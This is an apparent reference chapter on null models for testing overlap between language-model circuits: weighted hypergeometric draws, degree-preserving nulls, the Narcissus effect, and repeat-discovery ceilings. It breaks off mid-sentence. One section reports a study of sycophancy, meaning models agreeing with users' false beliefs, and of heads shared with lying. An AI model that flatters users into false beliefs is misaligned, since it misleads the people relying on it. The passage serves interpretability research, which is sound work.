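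A null model that swaps components only within the same layer and type cannot test the overlap in MLP blocks. Each layer has only one MLP block, so there is nothing to swap it with, and the null model always reproduces the observed MLP overlap exactly. The test then depends entirely on the attention heads, so researchers might as well report the heads alone.

Some heads add vectors with a much larger norm (length) to the residual stream than others do, whatever the prompt. Many importance scores grow with the norm, so a head with large outputs can rank highly on unrelated tasks. To account for this, researchers can sort heads into bands of similar norm and shuffle within each band. This doesn't control for any other reason a head might be generally useful, such as an attention pattern that suits many kinds of text. Wide bands also mix unequal heads, while narrow ones leave few heads to swap,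 and the head with the largest outputs may have no match.

### Drawing components with weights

A weighted null gives each component its own weight, so it can account for differences between heads in the same layer. The two standard statistical models for drawing unequally weighted items without replacement give different results.

One null model for components of unequal importance uses Wallenius' noncentral hypergeometric distribution, which *Who's Afraid of the Wallenius Distribution?* (Haines, 2025) describes with an urn of weighted red and white balls. Someone takes out balls one at a time, and the chance of taking a given colour is the total weight of that colour's remaining balls divided by the total weight of all remaining balls. The number of red balls taken follows this distribution.

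Kenneth Wallenius's 1963 thesis included data on 215 newborn rabbits, 95 of one genetic type and 120 of another. After three months 75 were alive, including 41 of the first type. With equal weights, we would expect about 33 of the survivors to be of the first type. Haines estimates that the odds favouring that type were about 1.7 to 1. When Wallenius's urn model is applied to circuits, the balls are components and each draw fills one place in a circuit.

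The other model is Fisher's noncentral hypergeometric distribution, which Fog (2006), in *Sampling Methods for Wallenius' and Fisher's Noncentral Hypergeometric Distributions*, compares with Wallenius'. Here each ball enters the sample or stays out independently of the others, and we keep only the outcomes with the right total. If there are $m_1$ red balls and $m_2$ white ones, *n* balls enter the sample, and ω is the odds of a red ball entering relative to a white one, then the probability of *x* red balls is proportional to

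$$\binom{m_1}{x}\binom{m_2}{n-x}\,\omega^x$$

Both distributions reduce to the ordinary hypergeometric distribution when all weights are equal. Fog notes that they approximate each other when the sample is small compared with the urn's contents and the odds are close to 1.

Circuits with a few dominant heads are far from that case. In the invented model, the odds of entering a circuit are 4 for a common head (0.8/0.2) and 0.034 for any other, a ratio of about 117. For circuits of 28 heads, Fisher's distribution then gives an average of 16 common heads per circuit, while Wallenius' gives about 19. Wallenius' average is higher because heads are drawn one at a time, and each draw will probably take a common head until nearly all of them are gone. Two independent circuits would share about 13 heads under Fisher's model and 18 under Wallenius' (own calculations).

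Researchers must estimate the weights for the model they intend to use. Fisher's model resembles a fixed cut-off, where each component passes or fails independently. Wallenius' model is closer to a search that adds one component at a time until the circuit reaches a set size.

When every component has a different weight, simulation is easier than a formula. A program draws one component according to the weights, removes it, recalculates the chances for the rest, and continues until the circuit is full. It does the same for the other circuit and counts the components the two share. Running the whole procedure several thousand times gives the expected overlap and a p-value. The score-weighted baseline that Sheng and Fu used for groups of connections is a null model of this general kind.

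#### A precedent in genetics

Geneticists faced the same problem when they tested whether the genes that respond to a treatment belong to a category, such as genes involved in cell division. The standard test counts how many responding genes fall in the category and compares the count with the hypergeometric distribution. This is the same test used for circuit overlap, with the category as one circuit and the responding genes as the other.

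Young, Wakefield and colleagues (2010) pointed out in *Gene ontology analysis for RNA-seq* that RNA sequencing, then coming into use, broke the assumption of equal chances. It produces more data for longer genes, so researchers detect a response more easily in a long gene than in a short one. A category full of long genes will therefore appear to respond even if the treatment is unrelated to it.

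To use GOseq, researchers first list the responding genes in the usual way. They then fit a curve that relates a gene's length to its chance of being on that list. Finally, they draw random lists of the same size, weighting each gene by the curve, and count how often a random list contains at least as many genes from the category as the real list.

Young and colleagues applied this correction to data on prostate cancer cells. It replaced about 20% of the categories that the standard test had picked out. The category for translational elongation, a step in making proteins, has short genes and rose from 92nd place to 8th. The "membrane" category, which has longer genes, fell from 16th to 702nd. On another dataset, the corrected results agreed better with those from an older technology that has no length bias, though the evidence was modest (p = 0.067).

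To save computing time, GOseq can replace the random lists with Wallenius' distribution, which uses one average weight for all genes in the category and another for all genes outside it. Young and colleagues found that the results differed very little from full simulation, but they recommended the shortcut mainly for weights with a moderate range. Weights in a circuit with a dominant head and a dozen marginal ones vary more widely than that, so full simulation is safer.

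GOseq corrects for gene length, a technical source of bias that researchers can measure without looking at which genes responded. Most circuit studies have no similarly independent way to measure a head's importance. Young and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem when they considered correcting for a gene's total amount of data, which depends partly on how active the gene is. That correction changed more than half of the significant categories, and they wrote that whether to make it depends on the research question.

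### Preserving the degrees of a circuit's nodes

Edges are unequal largely because the nodes they join are unequal. A few nodes in a circuit may have a very high degree (number of attached edges). If two circuits both have many edges into the same node, they will share some of those edges regardless of the tasks.

For example, suppose two circuits in GPT-2 Small each have 100 of the model's 32,491 edges, and 40 edges in each circuit run into the final node, which computes the logits. Only 157 edges lead into that node, so two random sets of 40 of them would share about ten edges, while the uniform null predicts that the whole circuits would share 0.3 edges (own calculations).

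A degree-preserving null keeps the number of edges into and out of every node but randomises which nodes those edges connect. Network scientists call this the configuration model. One way to run it is to repeatedly pick two edges in the circuit, *u*→*v* and *x*→*y*, and replace them with *u*→*y* and *x*→*v*, provided the neural network has both new edges and the circuit contains neither. Each swap preserves every node's degree, and after many swaps the wiring is close to random.

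Casiraghi and Nanumyan (2018), in *Generalised hypergeometric ensembles of random graphs*, avoid the repeated swaps by turning the problem into an urn. If node *i* sends $k_i^{\text{out}}$ edges and node *j* receives $k_j^{\text{in}}$, the urn contains $k_i^{\text{out}} k_j^{\text{in}}$ balls for the pair. Drawing *m* balls, one for each edge in the circuit, gives an expected number of edges from *i* to *j* of

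$$\frac{k_i^{\text{out}}\,k_j^{\text{in}}}{m}$$

The draws preserve the nodes' degrees on average. Giving the balls different weights, so that the draws follow Wallenius' distribution, can make some pairs more likely to connect than their degrees alone would imply. *Analytical Formulation of the Block-Constrained Configuration Model* (Casiraghi, 2018) uses these weights to model groups of nodes, which in a transformer could be layers or component types.

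The formula needs two changes for circuits. A transformer's edges run only forwards, so the urn must exclude pairs in which the receiver comes before the sender. The urn must also not produce the same edge twice, because a circuit can contain each edge only once. Swapping handles both restrictions directly.

Keeping the degrees fixed also keeps the nodes fixed, so the test cannot detect that two tasks use the same heads. It can only detect that they connect those heads in the same way more often than the degrees require, and in very small circuits it may not detect even that. In the earlier four-head example, one circuit had the edges R→C and L→S and the other had R→S and L→C. These are the only two ways to join the heads without changing a degree, so by chance the circuits would share both edges half the time and neither edge half the time.

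### Heads for sycophancy and lying

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, by Manay Pandey, is one of the few studies that test circuit overlap against more than the uniform null. It examines sycophancy, here meaning a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. Pandey asked whether the heads involved in sycophancy are the same ones that register a false statement in a task the paper calls "factual lying".

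The sycophancy prompts had the form "I believe the answer to this question is X. Am I correct?", with a right or a wrong X. The lying prompts asked whether a statement was true or false. The two tasks used different trivia questions, so shared heads could not come from shared facts. Pandey scored each head's importance by averaging its output at the last token separately over the true cases and the false cases, then taking the norm of the difference.

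In twelve models from five companies, the two tasks shared between 40% and 87% of their top √*N* heads, with a median of 67%. The share was highest in Gemma-2-2B, where the tasks had 13 of 15 heads in common, compared with 1.1 expected under the uniform null.

Pandey then shuffled the heads within each layer. In all eight models tested this way, fewer than one in 10,000 shuffles had as much overlap as the real rankings, so a shared preference for certain layers cannot be the whole explanation. The paper reports only p-values, not the expected overlap, so we cannot tell how much of the 87% comes from this preference. If both tasks used three heads from each of the same five layers in Gemma-2-2B, which has eight heads per layer, the expected overlap would rise from 1.1 to 5.6, but the probability of sharing 13 or more would still be only about 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ (own calculation).

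#### Large outputs

Because the importance score is itself a norm, heads with large outputs could rank highly on both tasks for that reason alone. To check this, Pandey compared the effect of zeroing the shared heads' outputs with that of zeroing the outputs of random heads whose output weights have equal norms. In Gemma-2-2B, zeroing the shared heads shifted the difference between the two answers' logits by 3.91, and zeroing the matched heads shifted it by 0.61. In Mistral-7B, the gap was much smaller, with shifts of 0.45 for the shared heads and 0.31 for the matched heads.

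These results suggest that the shared heads' norms don't fully explain their importance, but the overlap count is still not corrected for norm. Correcting it would require drawing random circuits from heads of similar norm, which the paper does not do.

Gemma-3-27B, which Pandey left out of the main analysis, shows why a null model needs to account for components of unequal importance. The heads in its first layer have outputs about 100 times as large as those in other layers. The two tasks shared eight of their top 15 heads, which is 70.5 times the overlap expected by chance. But the vectors that the top 20 heads wrote for the two tasks had an average cosine similarity of only 0.06, meaning that their directions were almost unrelated.

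That ratio implies about 1,984 heads, or 62 layers of 32. If each task's top 15 heads were all in the first layer, choosing 15 heads at random from that layer for each task would give seven shared heads on average, and eight or more 37% of the time (own calculation). An overlap 70 times what the uniform null predicts could therefore be unremarkable under a null stratified by layer.

Pandey also ranked heads by activation patching in three small models, which measures their effect on the answer instead of the size of their output. The tasks still shared 10 of the top 15 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 11 of 15 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 of 15 in Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama, the norm-based rankings had shared 21 of 32. (The paper gives the Llama patching result as 2.8 times chance, but with 1,024 heads it is 13.7 times. The published p-value of 0.001 matches the larger figure.)

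#### Unrelated tasks

Pandey also compared the rankings with those for unrelated sentiment and topic tasks and found overlap at four to seven times chance. He attributes this overlap to general reuse of components and contrasts it with the overlap of 12 to 25 times chance among tasks that involve judging correctness.

Overlap with unrelated tasks is a stricter baseline than the uniform null. The top heads for a sentiment task include heads with large outputs and heads that matter for almost any prompt. The overlap between sentiment and sycophancy therefore reflects all the inequalities that the other null models are designed to account for one by one, including those that nobody has measured.

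The paper does not name the model used for these comparisons. If it was Gemma-2-2B, the unrelated tasks shared about four to eight heads out of 15. Sycophancy and lying share 13, which is still well above that, but it is only 1.7 to 3 times the overlap between unrelated tasks, compared with 12 times the overlap expected by chance (own calculations). In another test on Gemma-2-2B, Pandey replaced the lying task with one that did not involve judging correctness, and the overlap fell from 13 heads to 5.

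Not every claim in the paper meets the harder standard. Pandey ran a third task in which the prompt tells the model to lie. In Gemma-2-2B, this task shared 6 of 15 heads with sycophancy, or 5.5 times chance, which is within the range of four to seven times for unrelated tasks. In Qwen3-8B, it shared 25 of 34, or 24.9 times chance. That result can't be judged against the same range, because the largest possible ratio is higher in models with more heads. Each model needs its own controls.

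A comparison in Llama-3.1-8B shows that overlap far above the uniform null can mean little in finer units. Pandey used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many separate patterns called features, and took the top 100 of 65,536 features for each task. Sycophancy and lying shared 41 features, 269 times the number expected under the uniform null. But sycophancy and sentiment shared 24, or 157 times the expected number, and lying and sentiment shared 32. Pandey concludes that the shared features help evaluate statements in general, with some emphasis on factual correctness.

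### The Narcissus effect

Each of these corrections makes the null model more like the real one, and at some point the null model may include the effect that researchers are testing for. Ecologists argued about this problem in the 1970s and 1980s. To test whether competition determines which species live together, they compared real islands with random ones filled from the species found in the region. But competition might already have driven some species out of the region and made others rare. The random islands would then reflect competition too, and the comparison would understate its effect.

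Colwell and Winkler (1984), in *A null model for null models in biogeography*, called this the Narcissus effect. They wrote that such tests compare nature with "a particular model of the world", not with randomness (quoted in McClain, 2007). Weiher (1998) recalled that some null models had built in so much biology that a significant result became very unlikely. *The tangled link between β- and γ-diversity* (2016) still found a Narcissus effect in null models of how the mix of species varies from place to place.

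For circuits, the objection has four steps:

1. A weighted null needs inclusion probabilities, which researchers have to estimate from observed circuits or importance scores.
2. If two tasks share a mechanism, its heads appear in both circuits, so those heads get high estimated probabilities.
3. High probabilities for the same heads raise the expected overlap.
4. Real sharing therefore raises the expected overlap along with the observed one, and the test may miss it.

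In the extreme case, researchers estimate the probabilities from just the two circuits under test. A head in both gets a probability of 1, and a head in only one gets 0.5. The expected overlap is then the number of shared heads plus a quarter of the number of unshared ones, so no pair of circuits can overlap more than this null predicts. For IOI and Colored Objects, the expected overlap is 25 + 7/4, or 26.75 heads, which is more than the 25 they share (own calculation).

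The same objection applies to the gentler null models. A within-layer shuffle keeps the number of components each circuit has in each layer. If two tasks use the same layers because their shared mechanism is there, the shuffle attributes part of the overlap from that mechanism to chance. A degree-preserving null keeps the number of edges at each node, so it has the same problem when two tasks use the same nodes because of a shared mechanism.

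#### Two questions about sharing

The objection is sound for the claim that two tasks share *any* mechanism. If every task in a model uses the same induction heads to find repeated words, then IOI and Colored Objects share a mechanism, but a weighted null that assigns those heads a probability near 1 will discard the evidence for it.

But researchers often want to make a narrower claim, that two tasks share something that most tasks lack. For that claim, discarding the induction heads is correct, and a null built from observed importance is the right comparison. The uniform null is misleading because it would make almost any two tasks look specially related.

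The choice of null model depends on the claim. To show that a model reuses parts instead of building a separate circuit for each task, researchers can use the uniform null or a stratified one, though they still need to rule out technical causes of overlap such as large output norms. To show that flattery is closer to lying than to judging sentiment, they need a null that includes what all the tasks have in common. Papers that draw this second kind of conclusion from a tiny p-value against the uniform null haven't tested it.

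*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a null that suits the narrower claim and needs no inclusion probabilities. It compares the top 0.1% of neurons across 46 tasks from several domains, and measures how much more the tasks overlap within a domain than between domains. For the null, it keeps every circuit fixed and shuffles the domain labels among the tasks 10,000 times. A neuron that every task uses raises both the within-domain and between-domain overlap, so it cannot produce a difference between them.

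#### Estimating probabilities from held-out tasks

Researchers can weaken the Narcissus effect by estimating the inclusion probabilities from held-out tasks instead of the two being compared. Any mechanism those two tasks share then doesn't directly affect the null model. If a head appears in 16 of 20 held-out circuits, its estimated probability is 0.8. A head that appears in none should get a small positive probability, because zero would make its presence in any circuit impossible under the null model.

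These estimates also need adjusting for circuit size. Under Fisher's model, researchers convert each probability to odds $w_i$, and then multiply all the odds by a constant λ:

$$p_i = \frac{\lambda w_i}{1 + \lambda w_i}$$

One λ is set so that the probabilities for the first circuit add up to its size, and another λ is set the same way for the second circuit. The expected overlap is again the sum of $p_i q_i$.

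The adjustment can reverse a conclusion. Greater-Than and Colored Objects have circuits of 9 and 28 heads in GPT-2 Medium and share four heads, compared with an expected 0.66 under the uniform null. If GPT-2 Medium had the 20 common heads of the invented model, circuits of these sizes would share 5.9 heads on average (own calculation). The four shared heads would then be fewer than expected for two unrelated tasks. Four circuits are too few to determine whether GPT-2 Medium has such a core of common heads.

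Using few held-out tasks also biases the expected overlap upward. If researchers use the same estimates for both circuits, each error is squared, so the errors do not cancel out. With *T* held-out tasks and no adjustment for size, this adds $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)/T$ to the expected overlap. In the invented model, the expected overlap would rise from 13.2 heads to 14.7 with ten held-out tasks, and to 13.5 with 50 (own calculations). Using a separate half of the held-out tasks for each circuit removes the bias but makes the estimates noisier.

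The choice of held-out tasks matters more than their number. Suppose a head belongs to a mechanism that the tested pair shares. If no held-out task uses that mechanism, the head's estimated probability of appearing in a circuit is near zero, so finding it in both circuits is strong evidence of sharing. If half the held-out tasks use the mechanism, that probability is 0.5, and under the null model the head appears in both circuits a quarter of the time. Excluding the tested pair from the estimate is therefore not enough when the remaining tasks are closely related to it. For example, IOI and Colored Objects could show no excess overlap when the held-out tasks are 20 others that involve picking a word from the prompt, but a large excess when they are arithmetic, grammar and factual recall.

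## Reference levels from control tasks and repeated discovery

Null models require assumptions about how likely each component is to enter a circuit. Researchers can avoid most of these assumptions by measuring two reference levels in the network itself. The overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks gives a floor, since it includes the components that most tasks need. The overlap between two circuits found separately for the same task, called the repeat-discovery overlap, gives a ceiling, since we can't expect circuits for different tasks to overlap more than that.

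If *O* is the observed overlap, *F* the floor and *C* the ceiling, the position of the result between them is

$$\text{position} = \frac{O-F}{C-F}$$

This has the same form as chance-corrected overlap, but it uses a measured floor instead of the chance level and a measured ceiling instead of 1.

Suppose two tasks have an IoU of 0.50, and random circuits of the same sizes would have an IoU of 0.03. The chance-corrected value is 0.48. If unrelated tasks overlap at 0.20 and repeated discoveries at 0.60, the position between those two levels is 0.75, so the two circuits overlap nearly as much as repeated discoveries of the same circuit do. If unrelated tasks instead overlap at 0.45, the position falls to 0.33. An error of only 0.03 in the observed IoU would then move the position by 0.2, because the two levels are only 0.15 apart.

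### Why identical mechanisms can overlap poorly

Suppose two tasks use exactly the same 20 heads in a model with 400. Each search for a circuit finds a random 80% of these heads and fills the other four places with heads that don't matter. Each true head has a 0.64 chance of appearing in both circuits, so the circuits share about 12.8 heads and their IoU is 0.47. If each search finds 90% of the true heads, the IoU is 0.68. If each finds 60%, it is 0.23 (own calculations). The mechanisms are identical in all three cases, so the IoU differs only because the searches miss different numbers of true heads.

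The ceiling can also differ between tasks. If discovery finds 90% of the 20 heads for one task and 60% for the other, repeated circuits share about 16.2 heads for the first task and 7.2 for the second. Circuits for two tasks with identical mechanisms would share 20 × 0.9 × 0.6, or 10.8 heads. The right ceiling for this pair is therefore the geometric mean of the two repeat counts, which is the square root of their product (own derivation). Spearman made the same kind of correction in 1904 for correlations between noisy measurements.

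The correction assumes errors are independent. If a method misses the same important head every time, repeated circuits will agree and the ceiling will be high, even though the circuit is wrong.

### Measurements of repeat-discovery overlap

Small changes to a discovery procedure can alter the circuit it finds. Chen and colleagues reran Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), which tests edges one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output. They varied only the order in which ACDC visited the heads within each layer, and the resulting circuits differed substantially.

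In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured the effect of changing the prompts used to find circuits. They used EAP-IG to find circuits for IOI, subject–verb agreement and Greater-Than in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. In one test they made 100 bootstrap datasets by sampling the original prompts with replacement. In another they generated new datasets, and in a third they reworded the prompts.

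| What changed | Mean IoU between repeated circuits | Prompts on which circuit and model disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample of the same prompts | 0.56 | 44% |
| Newly generated dataset | 0.79 | 30% |
| Reworded prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Surprisingly, bootstrap samples gave the least stable circuits. Two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two fresh datasets of the same size, so sampling noise alone does not obviously explain the gap. The figure for rewording also leaves out subject–verb agreement, whose prompts were too simple to reword. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum mean IoU of 0.8, over at least 100 bootstrap samples, for calling a circuit stable. The average circuit in their study fell below this minimum.

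They traced part of the instability to noise in the edge scores. When they measured each edge's effect exactly in GPT-2 Small, the effect's standard deviation across prompts was often about half its mean. With edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise, but edges near the threshold can still move in and out of the circuit.

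Changing the method's settings had larger effects. For IOI in the instruction-tuned Llama, one variant's circuit had an IoU of only 0.07 with the most typical circuit. But one of these circuits had only nine edges and the other six, so they shared one of 14 distinct edges (own calculation). The nine-edge circuit also disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts. The low overlap between these two poor circuits is therefore weak evidence about how repeatable a good circuit would be.

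Other studies report higher ceilings. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated its search for the circuit that handles animacy (whether a noun refers to something living) with three random seeds and different subsets of the data. The IoU between the resulting circuits was between 0.8 and 1.0. Since the ceiling varies this much, each study has to measure its own. A high value also has to be compared with a floor, because in Sheng and Fu's repeated extractions, random choices from the same candidates overlapped nearly as much as the extracted circuits did.

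To set a fair ceiling, researchers should hold the method fixed and vary only what will also vary between the two tasks, such as the sample of prompts. Using variants of a task is riskier because their circuits may really differ. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for different variants of the same task, using the top 5% of edges, and found mean IoUs between 0.30 and 0.66. Some of these differences were real. In one pair with an IoU of 0.46, the first variant's circuit had a faithfulness of only 39% on the second variant, while the second variant's own circuit reached 93%. A ceiling based on such variants would be too low and would make other pairs of tasks look too similar.

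### Changing only the frequency of words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, by Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, compared repeated discovery with a small change in the input. The task was to copy the word that had followed the same sequence earlier in the prompt, so after "A B C D … A B C" the model must predict "D". The researchers drew the words from four bands of frequency in the models' training data and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC on three independent sets of prompts per condition in each of five models from Pythia, a family of openly released language models, and obtained 75 circuits.

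Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, by 0.013 to 0.032, and the gap was statistically distinguishable from zero in every model. The last two columns of the table are this reference's own calculations. They use the uniform null as the floor because the study had no unrelated tasks.

| Model | Edges in circuit | IoU, same band | IoU, different bands | Chance IoU | Position |
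|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30.9% | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| Pythia-160M | 12.3% | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.07 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.01 | 0.95 |

In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rare and common words overlap at an IoU of 0.366, close to the ceiling of 0.385 for two circuits for the *same* band. The 0.366 therefore does not show that the model handles rare and common words by largely different mechanisms. The raw IoU between bands falls by half from the smallest model to the largest, but its position between the floor and the ceiling hardly changes. The exact position depends on the floor. If unrelated tasks in Pythia-1.4B overlapped at 0.25, for example, the position would be 0.86.

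In the same comparison for subject–verb agreement, Pythia-410M circuits from different bands had a higher IoU (0.69) than repeated circuits from the same band (0.63), which would put the position above 1. The same-band ceiling is a noisy estimate because it is based on three extractions per band.

#### Two mechanisms that are known to differ

Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested whether their method would detect a real difference. They trained small transformers on a task in which the first token determined whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. In six models, the two rules relied on different components. Ablating the attention heads in the layers after the first impaired copying but spared the memorised answers, and ablating the MLP blocks in those layers did the opposite.

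Circuits found repeatedly for the same rule had a mean IoU of 0.789, and circuits for different rules had a mean IoU of 0.211. Circuit size alone would have produced 0.141. On a scale where 0 is the overlap expected from size alone and 1 is the overlap between repeated circuits for the same rule, the overlap between different rules is 0.11, compared with about 0.95 for the frequency bands (own calculation).

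Unequal circuit sizes account for part of the difference. The copying circuits had 73 to 91 edges and the table circuits had 29 to 47, so two circuits at the midpoints of these ranges could have an IoU of at most 0.46. Using 0.46 as the ceiling raises the position to 0.22 (own calculation), which is still far below the frequency bands.

#### How many extractions a study needs

Bayat Makou and colleagues calculated that two to five extractions per band, depending on the model, would give an 80% chance of detecting gaps as small as theirs. They recommend at least five for models with a billion parameters or more. A study that expects a larger difference could use fewer. Five extractions yield ten same-task pairs, but these pairs are not independent measurements, because each circuit appears in four of them.

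They also suggest running at least three extractions and keeping only the edges that appear in most of them. This should raise the ceiling, but it requires a lot of computation. Their thresholds and 75 circuits took about 736 hours of GPU computing.

### Six tasks and five models

Li and Subramani provide the most detailed evidence on the floor. They studied two versions of Gemma 2 2B, two of Llama-3.2-3B, and Qwen3-4B on six tasks:

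- adding two-digit numbers
- evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)"
- IOI
- CopyColors, a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object in a passage
- ARC Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions
- ARC Challenge, a harder set from the same benchmark

For each task they took 1,000 prompts and scored every component on each prompt separately, once with EAP-IG and once with relevance patching, which changes how the gradient passes through the network. The top *K* per cent of components formed that prompt's circuit, and the task's circuit contained every component that appeared in at least *P* per cent of the prompt circuits. The main results use *K* = 10 and *P* = 50. They repeated everything with single MLP neurons in place of heads and MLP blocks.

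Each circuit was tested for specificity to its task by setting its outputs to zero (ablating it) and measuring the fall in accuracy. The specificity gap is the fall on a task from ablating its own circuit, minus the average fall from ablating the other five tasks' circuits.

| Units | Scoring method | Mean IoU between tasks | Specificity gap (percentage points) | Gap with mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
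| Components | EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Components | Relevance patching | about 0.38 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 0.12 or less | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons | Relevance patching | 0.12 or less | 26.8 | 30.7 |

With EAP-IG, the component circuits of different tasks overlapped at 0.56, and ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. Neuron circuits barely overlapped and were much more task-specific, except for IOI, where ablating the task's own neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.

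The scoring method affected overlap more than the task did. The two methods' circuits for the *same* task had an average IoU of 0.23, less than half the 0.56 between different tasks' circuits under EAP-IG. If researchers used 0.23 as the ceiling and 0.56 as the floor, the ceiling would be lower than the floor. They would therefore learn little about two tasks by comparing one's EAP-IG circuit with the other's relevance-patching circuit. Methods do not always disagree this much. In *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of a transformer that finds equations to fit data, circuits from two patching methods overlapped most when they were for the same operation.

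#### What produces the 0.56

The average of 0.56 combines a mean IoU of about 0.8 in the Gemma models with 0.35 to 0.43 in the other three (own calculation from the published circuit sizes). EAP-IG circuits in the Gemma models consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks, and Gemma 2 2B has only 26 of these. Two circuits of 22 randomly chosen MLP blocks each would have an expected IoU of 0.73. Almost all the overlap in Gemma 2 2B could therefore come from the method's preference for MLP blocks.

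In Llama-3.2-3B, the average circuit had about 38 of the 672 heads and 20 of the 28 MLP blocks. Drawing that many heads and that many blocks at random gives an expected IoU of 0.17, about half that of the actual circuits (own calculations). A shared preference for one type of component therefore explains only part of the overlap in this model.

The same circuits make the specificity gap hard to interpret. Setting 22 of 26 MLP blocks to zero would probably break the model on any task, and if every ablation is that destructive, the gap will be near zero whether or not the circuits are specific. With a *K* of 1%, where the ablation removes far less, the circuit for addition was specific in most models. Ablating a neuron circuit also removed much less, on average about 2,200 of Gemma 2 2B's 240,000 neurons. Some of the contrast between components and neurons may therefore come from how much of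 the model each ablation removed.

Li and Subramani also split each pair of component circuits into shared and unshared parts, using only components that appeared in every prompt's circuit. Ablating the shared part did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the components found only in the addition circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the remaining tasks, ablating the unshared components did about as much damage to other tasks as to the task whose circuit contained them.

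#### A random circuit for comparison

Removing any large part of a model does some damage. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) had already proposed comparing the effect of removing a circuit with the effect of removing random ones. Li and Subramani drew their random sets from outside the circuit and matched them to it in size and in the mix of heads and MLP blocks. They subtracted the accuracy after ablating the circuit from the accuracy after ablating the random set, then divided the difference by the model's normal accuracy.

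The result averaged 0.56 for EAP-IG component circuits, 0.11 for relevance-patching component circuits, and about 0.5 for neuron circuits with either method. So most circuits mattered more than a random set, although component circuits for logical expressions mattered hardly more than one.

The figure for EAP-IG components is probably too high. When a circuit contains 22 of 26 MLP blocks, only four remain outside it, so no random set drawn from outside the circuit can match its composition. A set with fewer MLP blocks would probably do less damage, making the real circuit look more important. Neuron circuits don't have this problem, because plenty of neurons remain outside them.

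#### Other thresholds

The contrast in overlap held at other thresholds. At *K* ≥ 5%, the mean IoU between EAP-IG component circuits stayed between 0.36 and 0.80 in each model. The overlap between neuron circuits never exceeded 0.12. The overlap between relevance-patching circuits was more sensitive to the threshold, falling from about 0.38 to nearly zero as *P* rose from 50% to 100% and the circuits shrank. The specificity gap for neurons also depended on circuit size. At *K* = 30%, it fell to 18.1 points for EAP-IG and 14.8 for relevance patching.

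Low overlap between neuron circuits could also be caused by noise. On average, the task circuit covered most of each prompt's own circuit for components (a median of 89% under EAP-IG) but only 4% for neurons. These figures don't measure repeat-discovery overlap, because a circuit built from 1,000 prompts could be stable even if single-prompt circuits vary. To place the neuron overlaps on the scale, researchers would need to find each task's circuit again on new prompts. The ablation results are better evidence that neuron circuits differ between tasks, because noise alone would not make ablating a circuit damage its own task most.

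#### Sparse features

Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so Li and Subramani also built circuits from sparse-autoencoder features. In Gemma 2 2B, feature circuits behaved much like neuron circuits. Their specificity gap was 28.3% of normal accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for components. The task circuit covered 17% of each prompt's feature circuit, compared with 9% for neurons and over 90% for components. The feature circuits were about a tenth the size of the neuron circuits but no better at combining consistency with specificity.

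IOI was again an exception. Ablating the 256 features in its task circuit left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each prompt's own top features greatly reduced the probability of the correct name. Li and Subramani conclude that the features common to all IOI prompts represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between prompts. Two tasks with the same template could therefore have overlapping circuits even if the model answered them in different ways.

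### Choosing control tasks

A good control task resembles the tasks under test in everything except the mechanism in question. If its prompt format also differs, the reference level will be too low, and overlap caused by the format will look like evidence of a shared mechanism.

In Li and Subramani, relevance patching gave IoUs of 0.46 to 0.86 among three multiple-choice tasks, CopyColors and the two ARC tasks, compared with an average of about 0.38 over all task pairs. Finding an object's colour in a passage has little to do with answering a science question, but both tasks end with choosing a letter from a list. Using addition as the only control would hide the effect of this shared format.

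These three tasks also share a corruption method, which reorders the answers so that the correct letter changes. A component that gives the same output on the original and corrupted prompts has an attribution score of zero. Reordering the answers leaves the question unchanged, so components that only process the question cannot enter the circuit. The circuit therefore consists largely of components that link an answer to its letter, which all three tasks need. Because the same tasks share both the format and the corruption method, the study cannot separate their effects.

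Researchers could use several controls to separate the overlap due to a shared format from the overlap due to a shared corruption. For two multiple-choice tasks, one control might have unrelated content but the same format and corruption, a second might share only the format, and a third might share neither. Comparing the overlap across these controls would show how much comes from each source. The strength of the corruption should match too. When Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the token vectors, the circuits they found depended on the amount of noise.

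Control circuits also need to be the same sizes as the circuits under test, and they should come from the same model. The sentiment and topic control tasks in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* avoid the mechanism under test. A control task that uses that mechanism makes the reference level too high, which is another case of the Narcissus effect.

### Randomised models and shuffled labels

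Researchers could destroy what the model has learned and measure the overlap that remains, instead of using another task as a reference. No published study appears to have used a randomised model or shuffled labels as a baseline for the overlap between two tasks' circuits, but several have used them for related purposes.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced ACDC, tested it on "reset networks". The researchers shuffled some of the weights within each layer, which disrupted the model's behaviour but kept features such as the average size of its activations. They wanted to check that discovery methods performed worse when there was no algorithm to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scan study that found apparent activity in a dead fish, turns this idea into a significance test. Researchers apply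 the same method to *B* randomised models, and calculate

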